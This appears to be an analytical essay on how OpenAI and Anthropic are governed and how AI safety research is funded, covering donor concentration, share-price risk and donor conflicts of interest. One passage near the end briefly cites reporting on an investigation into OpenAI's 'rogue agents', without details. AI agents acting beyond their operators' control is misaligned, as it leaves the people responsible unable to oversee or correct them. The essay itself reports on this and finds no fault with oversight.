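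OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 and completed it in October, when both attorneys general said they would not object. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is a much stricter duty than the balancing that PBC law requires.

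OpenAI seems to have removed its profit caps, since it announced that all shareholders now hold ordinary shares that rise with the company's value. This is the clearest case of mission drift in OpenAI's history. In 2019, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would receive everything above the caps, but investors later made their funding conditional on ending that arrangement. In return, the nonprofit received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion.

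Whether the nonprofit lost money in the exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to simplify, that investors and staff had been entitled to the first $1 trillion and the nonprofit to the rest. If the company produces $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old terms but gets $1.3 trillion under the new ones. If the company produces only $500 billion, the nonprofit gets $130 billion instead of nothing. It gets the same amount under both arrangements if the company produces about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit gave up most of its share of an enormous success, the outcome the caps were designed for, and gained a share of a more modest one.

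OpenAI's nonprofit did keep control, however. Investors' money pushed the company toward ending that control, but it backed down while two attorneys general who needed nothing from it were examining the plan. Public criticism alone might have made OpenAI retreat, but the attorneys general could have taken it to court, which most of the critics could not. Musk, an early donor, did sue, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

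The nonprofit may still hesitate to use its powers. Nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Gioino quotes Fried's view that these directors are no more constrained than those of 2023 were. A decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the foundation about $13 billion at the 2025 price. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Under OpenAI's usual procedure, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the safety committee has to step in if it disagrees.

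### Anthropic's first investors

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. Tallinn led its first large investment round, of $124 million, when a typical start-up raised about $11 million at that stage. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then a major donor to AI safety, led the next round, of $580 million. Spark Capital became the first ordinary venture firm to lead a round in 2023.

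Safety-minded investors offer a company some protection, because they are less likely to demand quick profits. But the protection can disappear when they sell. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators had to raise money for its creditors, and in 2024 they sold its Anthropic shares. The buyers included an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The shares carried no votes, so the sale did not affect control of Anthropic.

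Tallinn thinks his investment changed little. He has written that without him the founders could have set up the company and raised a similar amount just as easily, perhaps at a better price. In his view, they simply did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. He acknowledges that the names of sympathetic investors may have helped with recruitment. Before investing, he worried about appearing to endorse the company and discussed this concern with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. He still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

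He is probably right about the money, since investors were already eager to back well-known AI researchers. If so, he deserves little blame for speeding up AI development, but he also can't have had much leverage over Anthropic. His point about recruitment may matter more. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and some might have hesitated to join a company backed only by ordinary venture firms.

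### The trust

Anthropic adopted a more formal safeguard in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors, although Anthropic picked the first trustees. The trust holds special shares that originally let it elect one of the company's five directors, with the number rising in stages to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

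Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees should focus on extreme events rather than everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. They could, for instance, make sure managers have reason to test new models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. Because the trustees do not run the company, they have to do this by choosing directors who will insist on it and replacing any who don't.

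For three years, outsiders disagreed about how secure these powers were. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. But *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post, concluded from the company's charter that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers while its special shares existed. Outsiders could not easily settle the matter without the full trust agreement.

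Fried defended the shareholders' power to end the trust. He told Gioino that trustees who know investors can remove them will push the company in the direction they favor, but not too far. This might prevent another dispute like the one at Ben & Jerry's. But trustees who avoid anything most investors would strongly resist are of little use in a crisis, when protecting the public could mean giving up a lot of profit.

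### Anthropic sells shares to the public

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, describes five classes of shares. The trust holds a single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single founders' share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors.

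The public can buy only ordinary shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of those votes. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share of the votes, it follows the ordinary shareholders' vote. The founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

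The founders' votes far exceed their financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. Anthropic therefore has roughly 17 billion shares, and the seven founders together own about 10%. Each founder's shares would be worth about $14 billion if the company were worth $1 trillion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce their votes.

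Investors alone can therefore no longer end the trust. But according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Both groups own valuable shares, unlike the trustees. These rules protect Anthropic's managers from its investors, but they are much weaker at protecting the mission from those managers.

Of the four current trustees, one runs a health charity, one runs a security think tank, one chaired the Federal Reserve, and one teaches physics at Harvard. Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Weiss is concerned that outsiders with no conflict of interest usually know much less about a technology than the people who built it. The trustees might choose excellent directors and still have trouble judging whether a worrying test result justifies stopping a release.

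Investors keep some informal power too. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion and has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. It has to get the rest from customers, lenders or people who buy its shares. Employees who own shares may also leave if the price falls far enough, and staff who threatened to leave decided the outcome at OpenAI.

The listing did make the PBC duty a little easier to enforce. Any shareholder with $2 million of stock can now sue. Before, a shareholder would have needed 2% of the company, or $20 billion at a $1 trillion valuation.

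### Whether Anthropic has drifted

Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of how Anthropic would act. It could still be useful, because shareholders who bought after reading it will find it harder to claim that the company misled them if it later gives up profit for safety. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

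Some former allies have broken with Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 people protesting outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. They wanted a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. One protester, Jacob Coxon, was a researcher who had left Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remains true to its vision, which is to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety.

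The protesters' complaint concerns a specific decision, so the test can be applied to it. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. It also wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. The commercial pressure is clear, but Anthropic might have made the same choice without it.

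Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 offers a rough comparison. It had trained the first version by that spring but kept it for safety research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. At the time, it had no product to sell, and its money came mostly from people who worried about AI. It released Claude to the public only in 2023, after other companies had launched similar systems. The same founders now have customers and shareholders to satisfy, and they release some of the most powerful models in the world.

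This suggests that money changed Anthropic's behaviour, but it is far from proof. Holding a model back would have achieved less after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Anthropic's founders have also argued for years that safety researchers need to work on the most advanced models and that a careful company should be among the leaders. They might have done much the same with unlimited donations. In that case the critics disagree with the founders' own strategy, which a share that gives the founders control will protect.

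### Companies that foundations own

OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to show how well such structures last. Denmark has a longer record. Foundations control many of its largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, where a foundation holds about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes. These foundations have no owners, and they typically have to keep the company going and give some of their income to causes such as medical research.

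*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and three co-authors, found that foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often than other companies. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. Earlier work by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed Danish companies owned by foundations did at least as well financially as those with other owners. So companies can compete without profit-seeking owners in control.

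The comparison is limited because founders decide which companies go to foundations, usually late in life, after the company has succeeded. Suppose 30% of new companies survive their first 20 years, and half of those survive the next 20. If founders set up foundations only in the twentieth year, 50% of foundation-owned companies will survive the next 20 years, compared with 30% of new companies, even if the foundations have no effect. Researchers can compare companies of similar age and size, but a founder who gives his company away when he could sell it has probably always run it differently from other founders.

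In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Thomsen and Henry Hansmann found that companies were more profitable when the boards of the foundations that owned them were more separate from the companies' managers. They suggest that more distant directors judge the company more objectively, as an outside owner would. By this measure, the overlap between OpenAI's two boards is a weakness, though the study measured profits, which may not go together with safety.

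Survival is also the wrong measure of success for an AI safety mission. Novo Nordisk's foundation rarely has to choose between its purposes, because a company that sells more medicine can also pay for more research. An AI company's mission might require it to withhold its best product or stop developing a certain kind of system. The Danish companies rarely faced that choice, so their record doesn't show whether a foundation would give up most of a company's income for its mission.

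In 2025 Novo Nordisk's foundation used its control of the company in a crisis. Novo Nordisk was losing ground to the American company Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half. The foundation wanted faster and deeper changes than the company's board did. The board's chairman and all its independent directors left, and the foundation's chairman became chairman of the company's board.

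## Dependence on a few donors and on AI company shares

A research group with one large donor can lose most of its budget if that donor decides to stop funding it or goes bankrupt. Many AI safety groups outside the AI companies have relied heavily on Coefficient Giving. Much of the money that could reduce this reliance belongs to people and foundations whose wealth is in OpenAI or Anthropic shares.

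### How concentrated the money is

Economists use the Herfindahl index to measure how much a few firms dominate a market, and it can also measure how much a few donors dominate funding. It is the sum of each funder's squared share of the total. The index would be 1 if one funder gave everything, and 0.1 if ten funders gave equal amounts, because each share of 0.1 would add 0.01.

The donors for which Manifund gives 2025 figures provided a total of $566 million. Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72%, which adds 0.52 to the index. Longview's 11% adds only 0.01 because the index squares each share, which shrinks small shares much more than large ones.

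| Funder | Share, 2025 | Squared | Share, 2026 forecast | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 72.2% | 0.522 | 54.0% | 0.292 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0% | 0 | 13.5% | 0.018 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 10.6% | 0.011 | 10.8% | 0.012 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 6.2% | 0.004 | 3.5% | 0.001 |
| Macroscopic | 5.3% | 0.003 | 5.4% | 0.003 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | no figure | 5.4% | 0.003 |
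| All others, squared separately | 5.7% | 0.001 | 7.5% | 0.001 |
| Index | | 0.54 | | 0.33 |

A concentration index of 0.54 is equivalent to about 1.9 equal-sized donors giving all the money (1 ÷ 0.54). The 2026 forecasts give an index of 0.33, equivalent to about three such donors. The field is therefore becoming less concentrated, but both figures are well above 0.18, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines.

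The 2026 figure could easily be wrong. If the OpenAI Foundation and Longview give only half of what Manifund expects, the index will be about 0.40. Manifund describes Coefficient's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which may include some biosecurity. If only $800 million of that goes to AI safety, the index will be about 0.28. Double counting hardly changes the index, because it mostly affects the smallest funders.

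Funders missing from the list matter more. If governments, companies and other donors gave another $500 million in many small amounts, the index would fall to about 0.20. But a government grant to a university is little help to an independent researcher, for whom funding may be at least as concentrated as in the table.

### Counting by original donor

Dustin Moskovitz gave $29.0 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round and planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Most of Coefficient's billion also comes from him and Cari Tuna. Crediting all of this to the couple raises their share of the 2026 total from 54% to about 56%, and the index from 0.33 to about 0.35.

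This barely changes the index, but it matters a lot to anyone looking for a second funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has long been one of the main alternatives for people Coefficient turns down. Its grants nearly doubled in 2026, but all the growth came from Moskovitz. Jaan Tallinn contributed $34.1 million to the main round, almost exactly what the fund recommended in 2025, when he was its only funder.

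Moskovitz's money reaches different people this way because the fund's evaluators choose the projects, and they may support a researcher whom Coefficient's staff find unconvincing. But if Moskovitz lost his fortune or his interest in AI, the two largest sources of money for many small groups would both shrink.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety has already lost one major donor in a matter of days. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and by September its commitments had passed $160 million.

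By one estimate, about $32 million went to AI safety between February and August. Ought, the nonprofit that was building the research tool Elicit, received $5 million. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million for alignment theory.

The Future Fund let an unusually large number of people, more than 100, make or recommend grants, and they were responsible for most of the 262 grants. Involving so many people may have led to a better mix of projects, but it did not protect recipients when FTX failed, because every grant depended on the same fortune.

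In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw deposits that FTX no longer had. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

Grantees who were still waiting for their money had to find it elsewhere, and those who had already received it didn't know whether they could keep it. American bankruptcy law lets administrators recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it failed, even from recipients who knew nothing about fraud. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within that period.

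Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, agreed in 2023 to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. FTX's administrators demanded records about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety and tried to recover nearly $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure. Nobody seems to have published a total for what the Future Fund's recipients gave back.

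Other donors replaced some of the money. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, invited the Future Fund's grantees to apply for funding. But much of Moskovitz's fortune was in shares of Facebook's parent company, which lost about two-thirds of their value in 2022. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on long-term risks and became more selective. The field's two richest donors both had less to give in the same year, although they had seemed independent of each other.

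In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for research on wild animals, thinks effective altruists have learned not to rely too much on any one funder. The 2025 index suggests that those in AI safety had learned this but could do little to reduce their reliance.

### The OpenAI Foundation as a donor

The OpenAI Foundation could eventually give far more than Coefficient. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion when investors valued the company at $850 billion. The foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the payout rule for American private foundations, which generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. On that stake, 5% would be $11 billion. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger of Coefficient says he suspects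 the foundation will eventually become a private foundation.

For now the foundation gives much less. Its goal was to commit $1 billion across all its programmes within a year, which is less than 0.5% of the stake. According to a press report that Manifund cites, the foundation counts approved agreements towards this goal as well as money it has paid.

The OpenAI Foundation's three main programmes are AI resilience, life sciences and civil society. AI safety falls under AI resilience, along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation has said much more about its grants to community groups than about its grants for AI safety. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million for 208 local organisations in December 2025, followed by another $9.5 million. In October 2026, its *Supporting Communities* named 163 more nonprofits that would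 share $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism. The foundation also has a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities use AI in public services.

These gifts may do a lot of good, and recipients of the community grants can choose any company's AI tools or none. The gifts could still enlarge OpenAI's market by getting charities and cities used to AI. A grant to investigate how OpenAI trains its models would not benefit the company in this way.

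Some critics think the OpenAI Foundation should be separate from OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes how California let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies in the 1990s only after preserving their charitable assets for the public. The resulting foundations, such as the California Endowment, had their own governance. If the OpenAI Foundation were similarly independent, it would be a more credible funder of research on OpenAI, but it would lose its control over the company's directors.

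### Giving by Anthropic's founders and staff

Most of the Anthropic money isn't yet available to charities. The table's estimate of its value uses the closing price on November 23, 2026, which was $87.64 a share. The table's main source is *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

| Who holds the shares | Value | Commitment | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74B | The company has already put in 5% of its shares | No timetable |
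| Employees, with the company's match | about $70B | Shares that staff have pledged, plus matching shares | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders | about $118B | 80% of their equity, but they can change their minds | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

Anthropic's match gives employees a strong reason to donate. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. At about $87.60 a share, a longer-serving employee who pledges 10,000 shares, worth about $876,000, directs about $3.5 million to charity with the match. About half of the staff take part.

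Anthropic may also add 2% of the company to the Public Benefit Fund for every 50% its value rises above a baseline. The baseline is reportedly the $83 offering price, so the next addition could come at $124.50 a share. The fund's giving would then grow faster than the share price.

The founders' pledge is the largest sum and the least certain, since Anthropic's share prospectus describes it as a voluntary, revocable statement of intent. The founders need not hold back from giving for fear of losing control, though. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a founder can donate 98% of his ordinary shares and still help decide how the founders' special share votes.

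None of these commitments reserves money for AI safety. Anthropic has mentioned helping workers affected by AI and giving cash directly to particular groups. Its other recent gifts include $200 million for work on AI and jobs and $150 million for fellows who help nonprofits use AI. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Employees can choose their own causes, and charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are already seeking their donations.

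### Ransohoff's estimate

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, published the best-known estimate of how much this wealth might add to charitable giving. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, adds up three sums:

- OpenAI Foundation: 26% of $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's founders: 80% of their 13% stake in a $900 billion company, or about $90 billion.
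- Anthropic's employees: about $60 billion in pledged shares and matches.

The total is $370 billion. If the donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give away $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15%, the same calculation would produce $111 billion, which she rounds to $100 billion. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity.

The wealth figures already look low after Anthropic's listing. At the November 23 price, the commitments in the table total about $262 billion, compared with $150 billion for Anthropic in her estimate. Part of the increase comes from the Public Benefit Fund, which didn't exist in May.

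The main dispute is over whether donors will give 10% a year. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice, who runs the charity GiveDirectly, as saying that very rich people usually give about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce only $4.4 billion a year. Geneva Global also cites the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think of almost no major billionaires besides MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney who had consistently given 10% a year.

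Allardice's rate applies to everything that rich people own, most of which they have never promised to anyone, while Ransohoff's applies to money that a charity already holds or that its owners have pledged. The low rate is a reasonable cause for caution about the founders, who can still keep their shares. It is less relevant to the OpenAI Foundation, which can't spend its wealth on personal luxuries, though it can spend it very slowly.

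Employees' gifts may also be slow to reach charities. Many will go into donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the recipients later. The political theorist Rob Reich told Asterisk that these funds have no yearly payout requirement, and that the firms managing them earn fees while the money stays in the accounts. Berger replied that the funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich pointed out that many accounts can pay out nothing even when the average is that high.

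If the OpenAI Foundation paid out 5% of its assets a year, employees 20%, and the founders 1.2%, the total would be about $24 billion a year, using Ransohoff's own asset figures. The foundation's first $1 billion suggests that even this is too high for the next year or two.

The effect on AI safety depends just as much on the donors' choices. If donors gave a tenth of $37 billion to the field, donations would triple from Manifund's 2026 total of $1.85 billion. A tenth of $4.4 billion would raise them by about a quarter.

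### When AI shares fall

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. TechCrunch had valued the company's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledge, at $156 billion when the price was about $95. Canelakes calculated that they were worth $144 billion at $87.64. The $12 billion difference is more than six times what all of Manifund's donors expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

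High borrowing costs and turmoil at the chip maker NVIDIA had already unsettled AI shares that autumn. Pollard reports that sceptics doubted how much money donors would have to give. On November 23 the Nasdaq rose by about 6% after NVIDIA reinstated its chief executive, but Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4%. A donor whose fortune is in one company can therefore miss a recovery that helps other technology investors.

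TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI companies when that scrutiny was most needed. Redwood Research's part in the Hugging Face investigation was funded mostly with Facebook money, through Coefficient, so the argument applies more to the donors who may fund the next investigation.

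A moderate fall in AI company share prices would not necessarily force these donors to cut their grants. Manifund forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million in AI safety grants, which is about 0.1% of its stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI lost half its value, the foundation could make the same grants by spending 0.2% of its stake. The donors' giving depends more on whether they can sell shares when they need cash and whether they still feel rich enough to give. Anthropic's employees are more exposed, because a pledge of 10,000 shares pays for half as much research if the share price halves.

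A severe fall in AI company share prices would be different because it would hurt many donors at once. Suppose a laboratory has four donors, each with a 10% chance of being unable to pay next year. If their fortunes are unrelated, the chance of losing all four is 0.01%. If all four own shares in the same AI company and would fail together, the chance is 10%. The Herfindahl index of donor concentration is the same in both cases, so the field can look more diverse as Anthropic's employees become donors, even if it is becoming more fragile.

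If AI company shares crashed, investors in safety companies would probably pull back too, and AI companies might cut their own safety budgets. A crash caused by a serious AI accident would be the worst case for researchers, since they would have less money and much more to investigate.

There is also an argument for tying safety money to AI shares. Brigitte Roth Tran showed in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019) that a charity can have good reason to invest in companies whose activities it opposes. If those companies grow quickly, they do more harm, but the charity also has more money to fight it. AI safety donors who own AI shares would similarly have more to spend if AI advanced faster than expected. This strategy works only if donors sell some shares as prices rise and researchers can use the money in time. It fails if investors lose confidence in AI companies while the technology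 keeps getting more dangerous.

### When donors profit from the companies under study

Donors who own AI shares may also have a financial interest in what researchers find, even when share prices are rising. If a damaging report lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $2.2 billion. That is nearly nine times what Manifund expects the foundation to give to AI safety in 2026.

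There is no public evidence that the foundation has rejected a project for this reason, and it might never need to. Its staff could fund excellent work on pandemics and computer security while giving little to research on whether OpenAI trains its models safely. Readers could find no fault with the resulting papers, as with those funded by the tobacco companies' grants for genetics.

The interests of donors and the public also overlap. An AI catastrophe would be terrible for donors who hold AI company shares, so they have a selfish reason to want good safety research. But they lose money when a report embarrasses the company, whether or not the report prevents an accident, and they bear only a small part of the harm if a real danger goes unnoticed. They may also prefer to fund tests of a rival's models.

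Some of the field's longtime donors have the same conflict. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large investment round. Pollard reports that a spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna said the couple had moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. They did not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether it funds AI safety or how long it plans to keep the shares.

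### Giving the shares away or refusing the money

By default, Coefficient donates its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This addresses the conflict directly, because the charity bears the loss if Coefficient supports a law that hurts a company it has invested in. The charity's website, cited by Manifund, suggests that Coefficient could invest several hundred million dollars in this way by late 2027.

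The separation isn't quite complete, because Coefficient is also one of the charity's main donors. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $212 million of its own money for the charity's bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the donated shares do well, the charity may need less from Coefficient, which could then spend more on other causes. This gives Coefficient a much weaker interest in the shares than owning them would. The policy moves the risk of a crash to the charity without reducing it.

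The Astralis Foundation follows a stricter rule, refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It also has no dominant donor, which protects it from a loss like the collapse of FTX. By August 2026 it had raised more than $60 million for the year, so a funder can follow such rules and still grow. As Manifund describes it, the rule covers employees of AI companies but not people who only own shares in them, even though an early investor in Anthropic could have a far larger financial interest than a new engineer there.

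Refusing AI money can also increase dependence on the remaining donors. Without the OpenAI Foundation, the 2026 index rises from 0.33 to about 0.42. A testing group that also turns down donations from Anthropic's employees will avoid one conflict of interest but may have to rely more on Moskovitz. For a group that judges AI companies' models, avoiding the conflict is probably worth the added dependence. A group that runs courses or studies pure mathematics has less reason to refuse the money.

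### Rules for grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates or recommends grants to list relevant relationships and financial interests at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers can then suggest telling the other approvers about a conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer, or removing the person from the decision. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list, and Coefficient generally discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

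These rules are sensible for a small field in which grantmakers often know the applicants. They should stop an employee from approving a grant to his partner without anyone else knowing. But they apply to Coefficient's staff, not to its donors, and Coefficient does not publish the lists. A grantmaker with no AI shares could still avoid a project because he expected a donor to dislike it.

### Pooled rounds and regranting

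Lightcone Commons pools money from several donors. Its launch announcement tentatively listed $10 million from Tallinn, about $5 million from Moskovitz, at least $5 million from two anonymous donors, about $2 million each from two existing funds, and small sums from two individuals. The Herfindahl index for that list is about 0.25, lower than for the field as a whole.

By November 2026, Lightcone Commons expected the round to give away about $45 million, nearly twice the total on the original list. Its website no longer listed amounts for most funders or mentioned the anonymous ones, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra money came from new donors or from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

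Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on $10 million from others. This is a good way to attract new donors, but it could make a bad year worse, because the round might lose his money too if the others dropped out. Anthropic's match has a similar effect. When a longer-serving employee decides not to pledge a share, charities lose that share and the three Anthropic would have added.

Regranting spreads decisions among more people without changing where the money comes from. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 regrantors budgets of $400,000–500,000 each for quick grants. These regrantors can support an unusual project that a central committee would miss, and a researcher who loses one regrantor's support can approach another. If Tallinn stopped paying, most of these budgets would probably disappear.

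If Anthropic's employees gave through Coefficient, the field would have hundreds of new donors, but the same staff would choose the projects. Reich recommends organisations like Coefficient to donors who want to give quickly and effectively without hiring their own experts, and Coefficient is looking for donors who can give more than $250,000 a year. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of existing organisations such as his.

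### Selling the shares

Donors can reduce both their exposure to a crash and their conflict of interest by selling their AI shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation has the power to appoint OpenAI's directors through a special class of shares, so it could sell much of its ordinary stake and keep that power. Anthropic's founders could do much the same.

Selling a very large number of shares could push the price down. A donor who sold early would also have less to give if AI companies kept growing, and would lose the protection that Roth Tran described. But the donor could keep some shares for that protection and move enough money into safer investments to cover the grants already promised. Most of Anthropic's employees won't have this choice until spring 2027, so a research group that hires in 2026 because it expects their money is relying on a share price that nobody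 can know yet.
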